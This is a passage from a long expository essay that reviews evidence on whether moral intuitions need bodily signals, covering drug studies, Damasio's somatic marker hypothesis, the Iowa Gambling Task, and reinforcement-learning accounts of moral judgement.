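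Other people's disapproval doesn't make an act wrong. Neuroscience News' *Bodily Awareness Guides Moral Decision-Making* explains that the researchers measured consensus by counting how many participants chose each option, so the majority view was just the most common answer in that sample. A different sample can produce a different consensus, as the gap between the healthy groups in the hippocampus and vmPFC studies suggests. Someone who refuses most high-conflict harms could disagree with the majority in one group and agree with it in another without changing her mind.

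Neither experiment shows that bodily awareness causes agreement, because the researchers didn't change anyone's awareness. Another possible explanation is that some students were more conscientious. A careful student counts heartbeats more accurately and reads the dilemmas properly, whereas someone who clicks through them at random will often end up in the minority.

### Propranolol and the simple prediction

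Altering the bodily response can give better evidence of causation than measuring it. Propranolol is a common heart drug that blocks some of the receptors for noradrenaline, a chemical that speeds up the heart under stress. *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement* (Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 20 healthy people took 40 mg of propranolol and another 20 took a placebo. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had taken which. Ninety minutes later, everyone judged 15 personal and five impersonal dilemmas.

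The researchers took their prediction from dual-process theory. If the thought of smothering the baby makes a person's heart race, and this arousal pushes her towards refusing, then propranolol, which slows the heart, should weaken that push without changing how she counts lives. People on the drug should therefore approve of harm more often.

The drug slowed participants' hearts as intended, but those who took it rated the personal harms as less acceptable than the placebo group did. The drug group averaged 0.27 on a logarithmic scale and the placebo group 0.43, or roughly 1.9 and 2.7 on the original scale from 0 to 5. The groups did not differ on the impersonal dilemmas. They also did not differ when Terbeck and colleagues asked whether they would perform the act themselves, perhaps because most people were already so unwilling that their answers could hardly go lower.

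The people on propranolol were also more decisive, giving 29% of their ratings in the middle of the scale, compared with 41% in the placebo group. They took about the same time over personal and impersonal dilemmas, while the placebo group took about a second longer over personal ones. The group with the slower heart rate therefore made judgements that looked more like intuitions.

This result is consistent with one interpretation of Moretto and colleagues' recordings, that healthy people sweated because they were struggling against an aversion. Calmer people may struggle less and stay with their first reaction. Terbeck and colleagues suggest instead that propranolol strengthened the aversion itself, since the drug reduces aggression. Under either explanation, the strength of the aversion does not seem to come from a pounding heart.

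Propranolol also enters the brain and blocks receptors there, including in the amygdala, and earlier scans had shown that it reduces the amygdala's response to emotional pictures. The change in judgement might therefore have come entirely from the drug's effect on the brain. That effect could also have hidden an opposite effect of the weaker bodily signal. Even a result that matched the prediction would have been ambiguous for the same reason. Terbeck and colleagues say that settling the question would require a similar drug that acts only outside the brain.

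Propranolol also leaves much of the bodily response intact. The nerves that control the sweat glands work mainly through a different chemical, so people on the drug could still have had the skin response that vmPFC patients lack. The finding comes from two groups of 20 people who may have differed before they took anything, and the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance. *Noradrenaline effects on social behaviour, intergroup relations, and moral decisions* (Terbeck, Savulescu and colleagues, 2016) still interprets the finding as suggesting that general physiological arousal probably does not cause people to reject harmful acts. That is a reasonable guess, but one small experiment with a drug that acts in the brain is weak evidence for it.

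### A sedative that pushes the other way

Lorazepam reduces anxiety by strengthening the effect of GABA, a chemical that quietens brain activity. In *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024) gave the same people 0.5 mg of lorazepam on one day and a placebo on another. In their first experiment, 41 people said yes to 34% of the personal harms on placebo and 40% on lorazepam. An earlier study of the drug also found more approval of personal harm.

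In a second experiment, 31 other people answered two questions about each dilemma. One asked whether it was permissible for *you* to perform the proposed act, and the other whether it was permissible for others. Lorazepam raised the share of yes answers from 39.9% to 48.1% on the first question, but only from 51.0% to 52.5% on the second. Martinez and colleagues call the first a measure of choice and the second a measure of judgement, and conclude that the drug affects only choice.

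These labels are misleading because both questions were about what is permissible, not what the person would do. People on placebo held themselves to a stricter standard than they held others to, and lorazepam removed more than half of that difference. A person may need some anxiety to feel that an act is off limits for her in particular, even if she can judge other people's acts without it.

However, about two thirds of the increase in first-person answers in the second experiment came from the impersonal dilemmas, where yes answers rose from 44% to 61%. The increases for personal harms were only three to five percentage points. In the first experiment, yes answers to impersonal dilemmas fell from 64% to 48% on lorazepam. Neither change in the impersonal dilemmas was statistically significant on its own, but such large changes in opposite directions suggest that the five impersonal dilemmas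 in each set produce very noisy results.

Martinez and colleagues did not record heart rate or sweating, so their study can't show whether the drug changed any bodily signal. They also acknowledge that drugs of this kind may blunt empathy, which would make people more willing to accept harm regardless of their bodily state. The experiments are better evidence that unpleasant feeling restrains people than that bodily signals do.

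Propranolol and lorazepam both calm people down, but propranolol made them stricter about personal harm and lorazepam made them more permissive. The theory that people reject harm more often as their arousal rises can't easily explain both results. Perhaps felt anxiety matters more than a racing heart. People on propranolol reported the same mood and anxiety as the placebo group, so the drug may have slowed the heart without changing the relevant feeling. But nobody has compared the two drugs in the same people, on the same dilemmas, while recording both body and mood.

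### False heartbeats and induced disgust

Researchers can also add a bodily signal. Martinez and colleagues describe experiments in which people listened to a recording of a heartbeat they believed was their own. Those who heard a fast heartbeat volunteered more readily for a good cause and lied less for personal gain than those who heard a normal one.

The recording gave people false information about their bodies, and that was apparently enough to change what they did. A person who seems to hear her heart racing as she considers a lie may conclude that the lie is bothering her. That inference, even if quick, could occur without any real change in her heart rate. Or the sound may have made people nervous and raised their actual heart rates. Only the second explanation involves a marker in Damasio's sense. Martinez and colleagues cite no independent replication, and the experiments measured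 helping and lying, not judgements about right and wrong.

Disgust has a longer history in this research. Terbeck, Savulescu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged others' conduct more severely when hypnosis had made them feel disgusted. Other researchers induced disgust with foul smells, dirty desks or bitter drinks. The disgust was unrelated to the act being judged, so if it made people harsher, they must have mistaken it for a response to the act.

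Later work has largely undermined this finding. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined the results of 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect disappeared when they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated a well-known experiment with a bitter drink that had reported a substantial effect in 57 people. They tested 1,137 people across 11 samples and found no reliable effect.

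This counts against the claim that any unpleasant bodily feeling makes an act seem worse. It counts less against Damasio's hypothesis, on which a marker carries information because past experience has linked it to a particular kind of act. Disgust at a drink has no such link to a stranger's theft, and people may be fairly good at telling unrelated feelings like this from learned markers.

### Weakening a signal and removing it

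To show that a bodily marker is not necessary for a moral intuition, researchers would need to find the intuition in someone without a marker. Nobody in these studies lacked one. Even the students with the lowest skin conductance had working sweat glands and hearts. Most of the variation in the students' answers was unrelated to skin conductance. Such a weak correlation might mean that the body contributes little, or that everyone had enough of the signal that differences in its strength hardly affected their answers.

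Drugs have the same limitation at the doses that researchers can safely give. Propranolol lowered heart rate without eliminating the heart's response, and it is quite possible that a reduced marker works as well as a full one. If the experiment's result holds up, it does count against the more specific claim that the strength of a refusal rises and falls with the strength of the heart's response. Lorazepam can't be used to test even that claim until someone records its effects on the body during the dilemmas.

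Experiments with false heartbeats can show that a signal influences people, but not that they need it. Similarly, a smoke alarm can make people leave a building, but they can also leave because they see the fire.

The most useful experiment would use a drug that blocks the heart's response without entering the brain, record both skin and heart responses, and ask people both what is permissible and what they would do. If they still rejected the footbridge push as quickly and firmly as before, the case for a real-time signal from the heart would be very weak. A defender of Damasio could reply that the as-if loop had supplied the missing signal.

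## The brain's simulation of a bodily response

Damasio uses the as-if loop to explain how a person can have a marker without a bodily response. If the loop exists, a steady heart rate and dry skin provide little evidence about whether she needed a marker to reach a moral verdict.

### From the frontal lobe to the body map

The woman who once betrayed a friend's secret is now tempted to tell another. When she imagines telling it, her vmPFC reactivates the link it stored between this kind of situation and a tightening stomach.

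The two loops differ from this point on. In the body loop, the vmPFC acts through the amygdala, the hypothalamus and parts of the brainstem to change the body, and signals about the changes return to the brain's body maps. In the as-if loop, the vmPFC signals the body maps directly, and they take on the pattern they would have shown if her stomach had really tightened. Damasio locates these maps in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and in the somatosensory cortices, especially in the hemisphere that is not dominant for language.

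From then on the loops work the same way, and the pattern marks the option of telling the secret as bad. The pattern can bias her choice even if she doesn't notice it, for instance by changing the release of dopamine, a chemical that affects how the brain processes the options.

Damasio believes that the body loop came first, in evolution and in each person's development, and that the as-if loop later took over much of its role. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, compare the as-if loop, which has the advantage of speed, to the way the brain predicts the result of a movement before it receives feedback from the limb. They also report a suggestion by Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara that people use the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when they are predictable, but note that nobody has explained why. Sacrificial dilemmas specify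 their outcomes, so if Bechara is right, they should produce fairly little bodily response. That fits poorly with the sweating that Moretto and colleagues recorded before healthy people approved of a personal harm.

A verdict that depends on the as-if loop is "without bodily markers" only in the weakest sense, that nothing relevant changes in the body. The brain still represents a bodily response, and if that representation becomes conscious, it is a feeling. The loop therefore replaces the body's part in the process but keeps the marker.

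### Four decks of cards

The main evidence for markers in general comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, which Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994. A player receives $2,000 in play money and draws cards one at a time from four decks, without knowing that the game will stop after 100 cards. Every card wins a fixed sum, and some also carry a penalty.

| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in every ten cards | Result after ten cards |
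|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 each ($1,250 in total) | loss of $250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | loss of $250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $25 to $75 each ($250 in total) | gain of $250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | gain of $250 |

In the first experiment, 44 healthy people gradually moved to the good decks, C and D, while six patients with vmPFC damage kept preferring A and B. Two years later, the same researchers recorded skin conductance in seven patients and 12 healthy people. Everyone sweated after wins and losses. After a while, the healthy players also began to sweat before they drew a card, and they sweated more before drawing from a bad deck. The patients never developed this anticipatory response.

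In 1997 the group interrupted ten healthy players and six patients every ten cards to ask what they understood. Before the healthy players could explain what was wrong with the bad decks, they had started to avoid them and to sweat before drawing from them. About 30% of the healthy players never worked the game out but still played normally. Half of the patients, who lacked the sweating response, did work it out and still chose badly. This fits Damasio's account well, since the bodily signal seemed to guide players who didn't yet understand the game, and understanding it wasn't enough for the patients. People can similarly reach a moral verdict before they have reasons for it.

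### What the players knew

The interpretation depends on the healthy players not knowing which decks were better. Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that the Iowa group's questions had been too vague to reveal what people knew, so they asked 20 healthy players more detailed ones. Those who chose well could nearly always describe the decks accurately enough to justify their choices, and players already had some understanding by the twentieth card. Another 20 players answered the original questions and played just as well, so the detailed questions had not taught people the game.

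If players know which decks are bad, they may sweat because they know it, just as people's bodily responses to a moral dilemma may result from their verdict. Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that the hypothesis concerns emotional signals, whether or not people are conscious of what they are doing, and that a marker can help someone who understands the game. They also asked why people with correct knowledge sometimes choose badly if knowledge is enough. Maia and McClelland answered that players may try a bad deck to learn more about it. That seems to explain a healthy player's occasional lapse well, but it seems a poor explanation of why the patients who understood the game went on losing. Dunn and colleagues regard Bechara and colleagues' reply as a retreat, because the group's earlier papers had stressed signals that come before knowledge.

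### What the sweating measured

Dunn and colleagues also question whether the sweating helped anyone choose. Crone and colleagues tested 96 students on a modified version of the task, and only the best third of the players sweated more before bad draws than before good ones. The middle third learned the game without showing that difference.

The bad decks also have larger wins and losses. Tomb and colleagues (2002) rearranged the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger sums. Players still preferred the good decks, but they now sweated more before drawing from them. The sweating seems to have followed the size of the stakes all along. Damasio's group replied that markers can be positive as well as negative, or that the players had sensed the danger of a large penalty and consciously overruled it. But if sweating can mean that an option is good, that it is bad, or that it is bad but the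 player should take it anyway, then sweating does not predict much about what the player will choose.

A simpler explanation of why the patients lose is that they have trouble changing their minds. The bad decks pay well at the start, so everyone first learns to like them and then has to unlearn it. When Fellows and Farah (2005) reordered the opening cards to remove this early advantage, patients with vmPFC damage did as well as healthy people, which suggests that they could learn which decks were bad when they had no earlier preference to unlearn. The Iowa group argued that changing one's mind may itself require an emotional stop signal. Dunn and colleagues respond that this kind of relearning does not depend on an intact amygdala, whereas Damasio's account suggests that it should.

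Nearly all this evidence comes from one card game. *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test* (Jarrett, 2017) describes three studies in which Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow used a different game. Players pumped up a balloon on a screen and earned points with each pump, but lost the points if the balloon burst before they banked them. Sensors on two fingers measured sweating. Players sweated more after a burst, as one would expect if the body registers bad outcomes. But their level of sweating was unrelated to whether they then pumped again or banked their points, and Damasio's hypothesis requires a link between bodily response and choice. Jarrett warns against dismissing the hypothesis on the basis of one set of studies.

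### Whether anything could count against the as-if loop

A defender of Damasio can say that the balloon players used the as-if loop, which finger sensors cannot detect. People with spinal cord injuries at the neck, which block much of the feedback from the body, do the card task as well as anyone else, and so do people with pure autonomic failure. Here too, a defender can say that the signal may have come from hormones, facial muscles or the as-if loop. Dunn and colleagues object that it seems "virtually impossible" to find a case in which the brain receives no signals from the body and the as-if loop doesn't work either.

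If the hypothesis is compatible with both sweating and its absence, a flat recording cannot refute it, but a recording that shows sweating does little to confirm it either. This is a serious problem because the Iowa group's original case relied heavily on such recordings.

The best reply is that the as-if loop is a claim about particular brain regions that could be proved wrong. Dunn and colleagues suggest scanning people with spinal injuries during the card task to see whether activity in the loop accounts for their normal play. A moral version would scan people as they read the footbridge case and record their heart rate, sweating and breathing. When these measures showed no bodily reaction, the insula and somatosensory cortices would have to show a pattern like the one a real reaction produces in the same person. The pattern would have to appear before the verdict and be stronger in those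 who went on to refuse. General activity in the insula would not be enough, because the insula maps the body anyway. If people refused firmly without any such pattern, the as-if loop would not explain their refusal.

Brain damage could provide a harder test, because both loops end in the same body maps. If someone who had lost most of those maps but had an intact vmPFC still immediately rejected pushing the stranger, that would count against markers of either kind. If she approved of pushing him as often as people with vmPFC damage do, the hypothesis would gain support, provided she understood the case and other people's intentions normally. If she rejected it, a defender might still say that the relevant map was elsewhere, since the brainstem and hypothalamus also process signals from the body before the insula receives them. For the test to be fair, defenders would have to specify the relevant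 regions in advance.

Dunn and colleagues cite scans of 15 people with pure autonomic failure that found less grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate, two regions that help to represent the body's state. The as-if loop may therefore be weaker in these patients too, which makes it a less convincing explanation of their normal performance on the gambling task.

The low-conflict dilemmas raise a more direct problem. On Damasio's account, the vmPFC triggers learned markers through both the body loop and the as-if loop, so damage to it should remove the markers from both. Yet the six patients whom Koenigs and colleagues studied always rejected abandoning the baby and comparable acts. The as-if loop cannot explain these judgments. The patients may have reasoned their way to the answer, or some cruder response may have survived, since Damasio allows a simpler route for basic stimuli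 such as a sudden noise. If neither explanation holds, these were moral intuitions without a marker in either loop.

### Preferences or foresight

It is also unclear what markers are supposed to do. Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, traces the confusion to Damasio's best-known patient, Elliot, who lost the vmPFC on both sides in an operation for a brain tumour. Elliot could spend hours comparing restaurants' seating plans and menus without being able to choose one. But he also rashly put all his money into a business with a man of doubtful reputation, against his family's warnings, and went bankrupt.

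Damasio's explanations vary in the same way. He sometimes describes markers as preferences in bodily form, which implies that a person without them would be unable to decide on anything. At other times he says they make people consider long-term outcomes, which implies that a person without them would choose whatever brings an immediate reward. Colombetti argues that these are separate hypotheses and that the card game supports neither.

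The game does not require foresight. A player who cared only about the next card would also begin with A and B, since deck B does not produce a loss until its ninth card. Such a player would leave both decks once the penalties mounted. The patients do have preferences, because they reliably choose the bad decks. People with damage to the amygdala on both sides do the same, although they do not even sweat after wins and losses.

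If the preference hypothesis were true, moral intuition would require markers. Without one, keeping the baby and abandoning it would seem about equally good until the person had reasoned it through. The vmPFC patients' refusals are evidence against this. Still, Colombetti thinks the hypothesis is very hard to disprove as it stands, because Damasio counts almost any change in the body, or the brain's representation of one, as a marker.

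The foresight hypothesis would apply to fewer moral intuitions. It could explain why someone feels uneasy about keeping the extra money when a bank teller overpays her, since she may later feel guilty or get caught. It cannot easily explain why pushing the stranger seems wrong, because his death is immediate and people who would push him are hardly ignoring the consequences. If markers only make people farsighted, many moral intuitions could arise without them.

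### Noticing and acting

Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, divide a decision into five stages: noticing that one has to decide, thinking of options, deliberating about them, evaluating them and acting. A marker might be necessary at a given stage or merely useful, and it might improve speed, accuracy or both. Linquist and Bartol count 38 possible hypotheses. Damasio usually assigns markers a role in the middle stages, especially evaluation, but they think his own evidence fits the first and last stages better.

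They imagine a girl who runs into the road after a ball and is scolded. The next time the ball rolls away, a marker interrupts her game and makes her think about traffic. This marker alerts her that she has a decision to make, but other processes make the decision. A marker at the last stage would instead motivate her to act on a decision she had already made.

Much of their case rests on how well Elliot did in the laboratory. He thought of more solutions to social problems than other people did, and he listed more consequences when asked about temptations such as the bank teller's mistake. His answers to moral dilemmas were as sophisticated as those of other adults. In one dilemma, a psychiatrist refuses to treat a man who killed a fellow castaway for food. Elliot said the psychiatrist was wrong, because his duty was to treat patients, not to judge whether they deserved it. At home, however,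 Elliot woke up with no apparent drive to wash, eat or go to work.

In an early skin conductance experiment, patients with vmPFC damage showed no response when they looked at disturbing pictures in silence, but they responded normally when they described the pictures aloud. Linquist and Bartol suspect that the patients could still have the response, but that perceiving the pictures failed to trigger it.

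If markers help people notice decisions, someone without them might answer moral questions very well and yet walk past an injured stranger without realizing that she had a decision to make. Sacrificial dilemmas would not reveal this, because the researcher presents the decision to her. If markers motivate action, she might know at once that keeping the teller's money was wrong and keep it anyway. In both cases she could reach the moral verdict without a marker. A functional substitute would have to alert her to the decision in the first case and motivate her to act in the second.

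The evidence for this view is thin, as Linquist and Bartol partly acknowledge. Much of it concerns one man, Elliot, and the reports about him conflict. He answered moral dilemmas without hesitation according to a 1985 paper, but needed prompting according to one from 1991. Their view also has trouble explaining why patients with vmPFC damage give different answers to high-conflict dilemmas. A lack of motivation can't easily explain this, since the difference also appeared when Moretto and colleagues asked what was appropriate. Elliot's good results don't remove this difficulty, because his examiners scored the quality of his moral reasoning, and a person can reason well about duties while giving unusually little weight to the harm of pushing someone off a bridge.

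## Action values learned from reward and punishment

A child who shoves others usually makes them cry and often gets scolded. After this has happened a few times, she may hold back without thinking about the consequences. In 2013, the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed that many moral intuitions arise in roughly this way. On their account, the brain stores a value for each kind of action based on its past outcomes, and a bad enough value makes the action seem wrong. This process requires no bodily signal, real or simulated.

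### Cached values and outcome values

Both proposals borrow from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. Crockett's *Models of morality* (2013) describes a "model-based" system that searches a tree of possible actions and their outcomes, and favours the action with the best outcome. This system can plan ahead, but the search becomes unmanageable when the tree has too many branches.

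A "model-free" system attaches a value directly to an action in a given situation, based on what followed that action in the past, without using such a tree. For example, pushing a door has a positive value and pushing a person has a negative one. Comparing these stored, or "cached", action values is quick, but they don't reflect what the action will do this time.

*Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) describes an experiment that shows the difference between valuing an action and valuing its outcome. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Once they had eaten their fill, they no longer wanted the food, but rats with damage to the model-based system kept pressing the lever because that action still had value for them.

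Cushman thinks something similar happens in the footbridge case. Pushing people has usually led to distress or punishment, so it has a negative cached value even when a push would save five lives. Flipping a switch has no such history, so it lacks that negative value. The model-based system assigns a higher value to sacrificing one person in both cases, so the two systems conflict only in the footbridge case.

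Cushman prefers this contrast to the older one between emotion and reasoning. Arithmetic is enough to know that five is more than one, but a person also has to care about saving five people rather than one. Both systems therefore assign value, one to actions and the other to their outcomes.

Few people have pushed anyone off a bridge, so the cached value of pushing someone can't depend only on personal experience. Crockett suggests that people also learn by watching others and from their parents' warnings. The model-based system may also train the model-free one by running through imaginary cases, so that a person acquires a cached value for shooting someone without having held a gun. Ayars considers the evidence for cached values learned by observation tentative, since only some brain-imaging studies have found the expected learning signal.

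### A worked example

The simplest rule for updating a cached value is:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the cached value of the action, and r is the reward that just followed it, which is negative for a punishment. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, or how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the value. The arrow means the result replaces the old Q.

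Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child starts with no view about pushing people, so Q is 0, and that each push brings a punishment of −10. With α at 0.3, the first punishment lowers Q to 0 + 0.3 × (−10 − 0) = −3. The second lowers it to −3 + 0.3 × (−10 + 3) = −5.1, and the third to −6.57. Each step is smaller than the last because the punishment surprises her less each time.

Years later she considers the footbridge case. Pushing would save five people and kill one, so its outcome value is +4. Crockett describes models that add up the values from the different systems and convert the totals into probabilities of acting. In the table, refusing to act scores 0, and the chance of saying yes is given by a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−total)).

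| Case | Cached value | Outcome value | Total | Chance of saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0 | +4 | +4 | 98% |
| Push | −6.57 | +4 | −2.57 | 7% |
| Push, with half the weight on the cached value | −3.29 | +4 | +0.72 | 67% |

In the trolley problem, a person who judges actions by values learned from past reward and punishment accepts diverting the trolley with a switch but rejects pushing someone in front of it, as most people do. The value she has learned for pushing is the same whether the push saves five people or nobody. Greene argues that this is why learned values mislead people in unfamiliar cases.

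The last row may help explain the effects of vmPFC damage. Crockett suggests that the medial prefrontal cortex brings cached values into moral judgements, so damage there would weaken their influence. A patient whose cached values counted for half as much would tend to approve of the push. She would still refuse to abandon her baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, because the outcome is also bad, so the total stays negative however little the cached values count. Koenigs and colleagues found this pattern in their six patients, and this explanation does not require a bodily signal.

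It is an explanation after the fact, though. With these numbers, any weight below about 0.61 makes the push acceptable, and we can't learn a real patient's weight from the example. The damage might also have removed both a bodily signal and the influence of cached values, in which case we can't tell from the patients' verdicts which loss mattered.

### A reflex against acting

Crockett adds a third system, which she calls Pavlovian. People can learn what to expect from a situation, but on her account their basic reactions to good and bad prospects are fixed. They approach good prospects and withdraw from bad ones. One such reaction is to do nothing, which is often sensible when some actions could end badly.

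In the footbridge case, the prospect of a scream and a terrified face might trigger this reaction and count against pushing, in addition to any cached value. Crockett cites evidence that links such reactions to serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Enhancing serotonin function made people less willing to sacrifice someone, as her account predicts.

This system is a less clear-cut substitute for bodily markers than cached values are, because freezing and flinching are bodily responses, and a person might notice herself tense up and take that as a warning. In Crockett's model, though, the expectation of harm suppresses the action directly, whether or not her brain registers a change in her body.

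Crockett also reports that stress shifts control from the model-based to the model-free system and makes people less willing to sacrifice someone. Bodily arousal could then affect a moral judgment by changing how much weight cached values receive, without marking any option as bad. The propranolol experiment does not fit this easily, because the people with slower heart rates were stricter about personal harm.

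### Where the body could still come in

The update rule has no term for bodily states such as a heartbeat or a tight stomach, and a computer can run it on numbers a programmer has typed in. In people, the prediction error seems to involve brain cells that release dopamine, and its effect on a stored value need not pass through the body or the brain's body maps. If the proposal is right, a person could reject the push with both the body loop and the as-if loop inactive. She might still feel averse to pushing, so her judgement could still involve affect.

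People's cached values may still depend on bodily responses, however. Ayars describes an experiment in which Cushman and colleagues had people perform pretend harms, such as smacking a baby doll against a table or pointing a fake gun at an experimenter. The participants knew nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels narrowed, which is a bodily sign of aversion. Performing the acts was more aversive than watching them, so the reaction can't have come only from picturing an injury.

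Cushman takes this as evidence of a value attached to the action itself. Damasio could cite the same result as evidence for markers, since by a marker he means a learned link between a kind of act and a bodily response. The cached value might both discourage the act and narrow the blood vessels, or the bodily response might itself discourage the act. People with pure autonomic failure could help decide between these explanations. If they hesitated as much as anyone else before smacking the doll, the bodily response would look like a by-product.

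The body might also matter earlier, while the values are forming. For an animal, r is typically something like food or pain, and a child may learn that hitting is bad partly because the other child's crying upsets her physically. The cached value could then guide her judgment as an adult without bodily input, even though she needed her body to learn it. This would fit the finding that vmPFC damage impairs easy moral verdicts more when it occurs in infancy than in adulthood, although such damage disrupts much else besides the reward signal.

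Not every r has to be a bodily event. In fuller versions of the rule, a step that leads to an action with a bad value acquires a bad value itself. If hitting already has a cached value of −6, a child can learn to avoid picking up a stick in anger because that tends to lead to hitting. The values of imagined outcomes can be used in the same way. It is still an open question whether such a chain has to start from something like pain. In a machine, it can start from any number, including one that depends on artificial bodily needs.

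### Sparing a stranger electric shocks

In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) tested whether people rely on cached values when they learn to avoid hurting someone. They recruited 41 adults and analysed the choices of 36. Each participant played 272 rounds of a game, half to avoid painful electric shocks to themselves and half to avoid shocks to a stranger. The participant and the stranger had only waved to each other from either side of a door.

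Each round started with a choice between two images. One image led to, say, a blue zone about 70% of the time and otherwise to a yellow zone, while the other image did the reverse. In the zone, the participant chose between two pictures, and a symbol showed whether the result was a shock. The chance of a shock from each picture drifted during the game, so participants had to keep learning. The researchers said they would deliver a tenth of the shocks for real at the end.

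The rare transitions show how someone is learning. Suppose a participant picks the image that usually leads to blue, lands in yellow by bad luck and gets a shock. If she relies on cached values, she will avoid that image next time because choosing it led to a shock. If she uses a model of the game, she will pick it again because it is still her best chance of avoiding yellow.

Participants used both cached values and a model of the game, but they relied more on cached values when the stranger was at risk. In the computational model that best fitted their choices, a weight of 0 meant relying only on cached values and a weight of 1 only on the model of the game. The average weight was 0.55 when participants protected themselves and 0.45 when they protected the stranger. The difference arose mainly because people switched images more often after a shock to the stranger than after a shock to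 themselves. They probably weren't just paying less attention when the stranger was at risk, since they responded to the absence of a shock in much the same way in both cases.

This is good evidence that people form cached values for actions that hurt others. It is weaker evidence about moral intuition, because participants were learning which image to avoid, not whether shocking a stranger is wrong. Lockwood and colleagues also acknowledge that choices in this kind of game can look model-free when people are using a different or more complicated model.

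Participants who more strongly rejected harming one innocent person to help several others also tended to rely more on cached values when protecting the stranger. In this exploratory analysis of 36 people, the correlation was 0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation.

A second test did not turn out as Cushman's theory suggests. Participants judged how wrong 23 harmful actions were, and the researchers measured how closely each person's judgements followed the victim's suffering and the unpleasantness of performing the act. If cached values make acts feel wrong to perform, people who rely on them heavily should be sensitive to that unpleasantness. Lockwood and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two. Several signs of model-free learning were instead associated with sensitivity to suffering. Lockwood and colleagues point out that cached values respond directly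 to recent outcomes, and in this game the outcome was someone's pain. That may be right, but then the experiment doesn't support the step from a cached value to an aversion that ignores consequences, which Cushman needs to explain the footbridge case.

Nobody received a shock during the game, so participants were learning from a symbol rather than from pain at that moment. But they had all felt the shocks beforehand, when the researchers adjusted the intensity for each person, so the symbol may have set off a bodily reaction. The brain signal that distinguished the stranger's shocks from the participant's own appeared in the thalamus and extended into the neighbouring caudate. The thalamus helps process pain, including its unpleasantness, so the scans don't rule out a role for the body either.

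### Aversion without condemnation

Ayars accepts that people have cached values but doubts that these can fully explain moral verdicts. She imagines a man, Sam, who has coffee at the same café every morning. One day an armed robber threatens to shoot the customers. Sam expected a pleasant half-hour, so the prediction error is enormous, and the cached value of going to cafés falls sharply. He may never visit one again. But he is unlikely to think it wrong for other people to go to cafés, or to feel guilty if he goes back himself.

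The update rule produces a single number, Q, with no record of where it came from. If going to cafés and pushing people both have a Q of −6.57, nothing in that number makes one dangerous and the other wrong. Cushman's own experiment raises a similar problem. People who hated smacking the doll presumably did not think it was immoral, since they knew it was a doll.

Cushman and colleagues had already tried to connect aversion with condemnation by suggesting that people judge others according to how upset they imagine they would be doing the same thing themselves. In one of their studies, people who disliked the idea of harmless but violent-looking acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, were also less willing to approve of sacrificing someone. Ayars objects that people who care strongly about a rule against harming others might dislike both the stage stabbing and the sacrifice,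 without either attitude causing the other. The suggestion also doesn't help with Sam's case, since he would be just as upset to imagine himself in the queue at the café.

Ayars thinks the theory is probably missing the recognition that an act breaks a moral rule. A cached aversion might then give the rule its force, so that people condemn the push both because it is intentional harm and because pushing people feels bad. She notes that this would remove much of the theory's appeal, which was that it seemed to explain moral judgement from simple learning and an understanding of harm, without stored rules.

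Her objection is convincing as a point about moral judgement, but it does not count against cached values as a substitute for bodily markers. A tight stomach doesn't distinguish danger from wrongdoing either. If a bodily marker needs a rule to make that distinction, a cached value that needs the same rule can still replace it.

### How much a person's history matters

If cached values come from experience, people with different experience should judge differently, and Ayars sees little evidence that they do. About 90% of people condemn the footbridge push, and so do children as young as three. Boys use physical force and watch violence more than girls do, so if values were learned this way, she would expect men to be more opposed to pushing than women. But among 8,778 people who answered dilemmas online, men were slightly more willing than women to accept such sacrifices. Answers also differed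 little between cultures and levels of education, although exposure to violence varies a good deal with social background.

The update rule provides part of an answer. With the invented numbers, ten punishments take the cached value of pushing to −9.72 and twenty take it to −9.99, so doubling the number of punishments makes almost no difference. Two are enough to outweigh the four lives. Even if half of a child's pushes went unpunished, Q would settle around −5 and she would still reject the push. Very different childhoods could therefore lead to the same verdict. Ayars anticipates a reply of this kind, that a little conditioning is enough, and asks for evidence of it.

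The theory's prediction about men and women also depends on what usually follows a push. Boys whose rough play mostly ends in laughter would have a less negative cached value for pushing than girls who are scolded every time, so they would be a little more permissive. The theory can therefore accommodate the small difference in the online data, but it could have accommodated the opposite difference just as easily. The comparison can't test the theory until someone measures what children's pushes lead to.

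Changing the outcomes of people's choices is a better test. *Learning From Outcomes Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules versus Cost-Benefit Reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2026) reports four experiments that did this. In them, 2,328 people faced realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. They saw the consequences of each decision before the next dilemma. Over 13 choices, people adapted how far they relied on each approach. An earlier version (Maier, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) reports that the learning carried over to people's answers on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale.

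This weakens the objection, since a short history of good and bad results evidently can change moral decisions. But the participants learned about ways of deciding, not about a kind of act such as pushing. The result is compatible with Cushman's theory, which allows for cached values of mental acts, including applying a rule. The participants may equally have reasoned that weighing costs and benefits was working well in this series of dilemmas, which would be model-based learning. Thirteen choices in an experiment also can't show where a three-year-old's verdict on the footbridge comes from.

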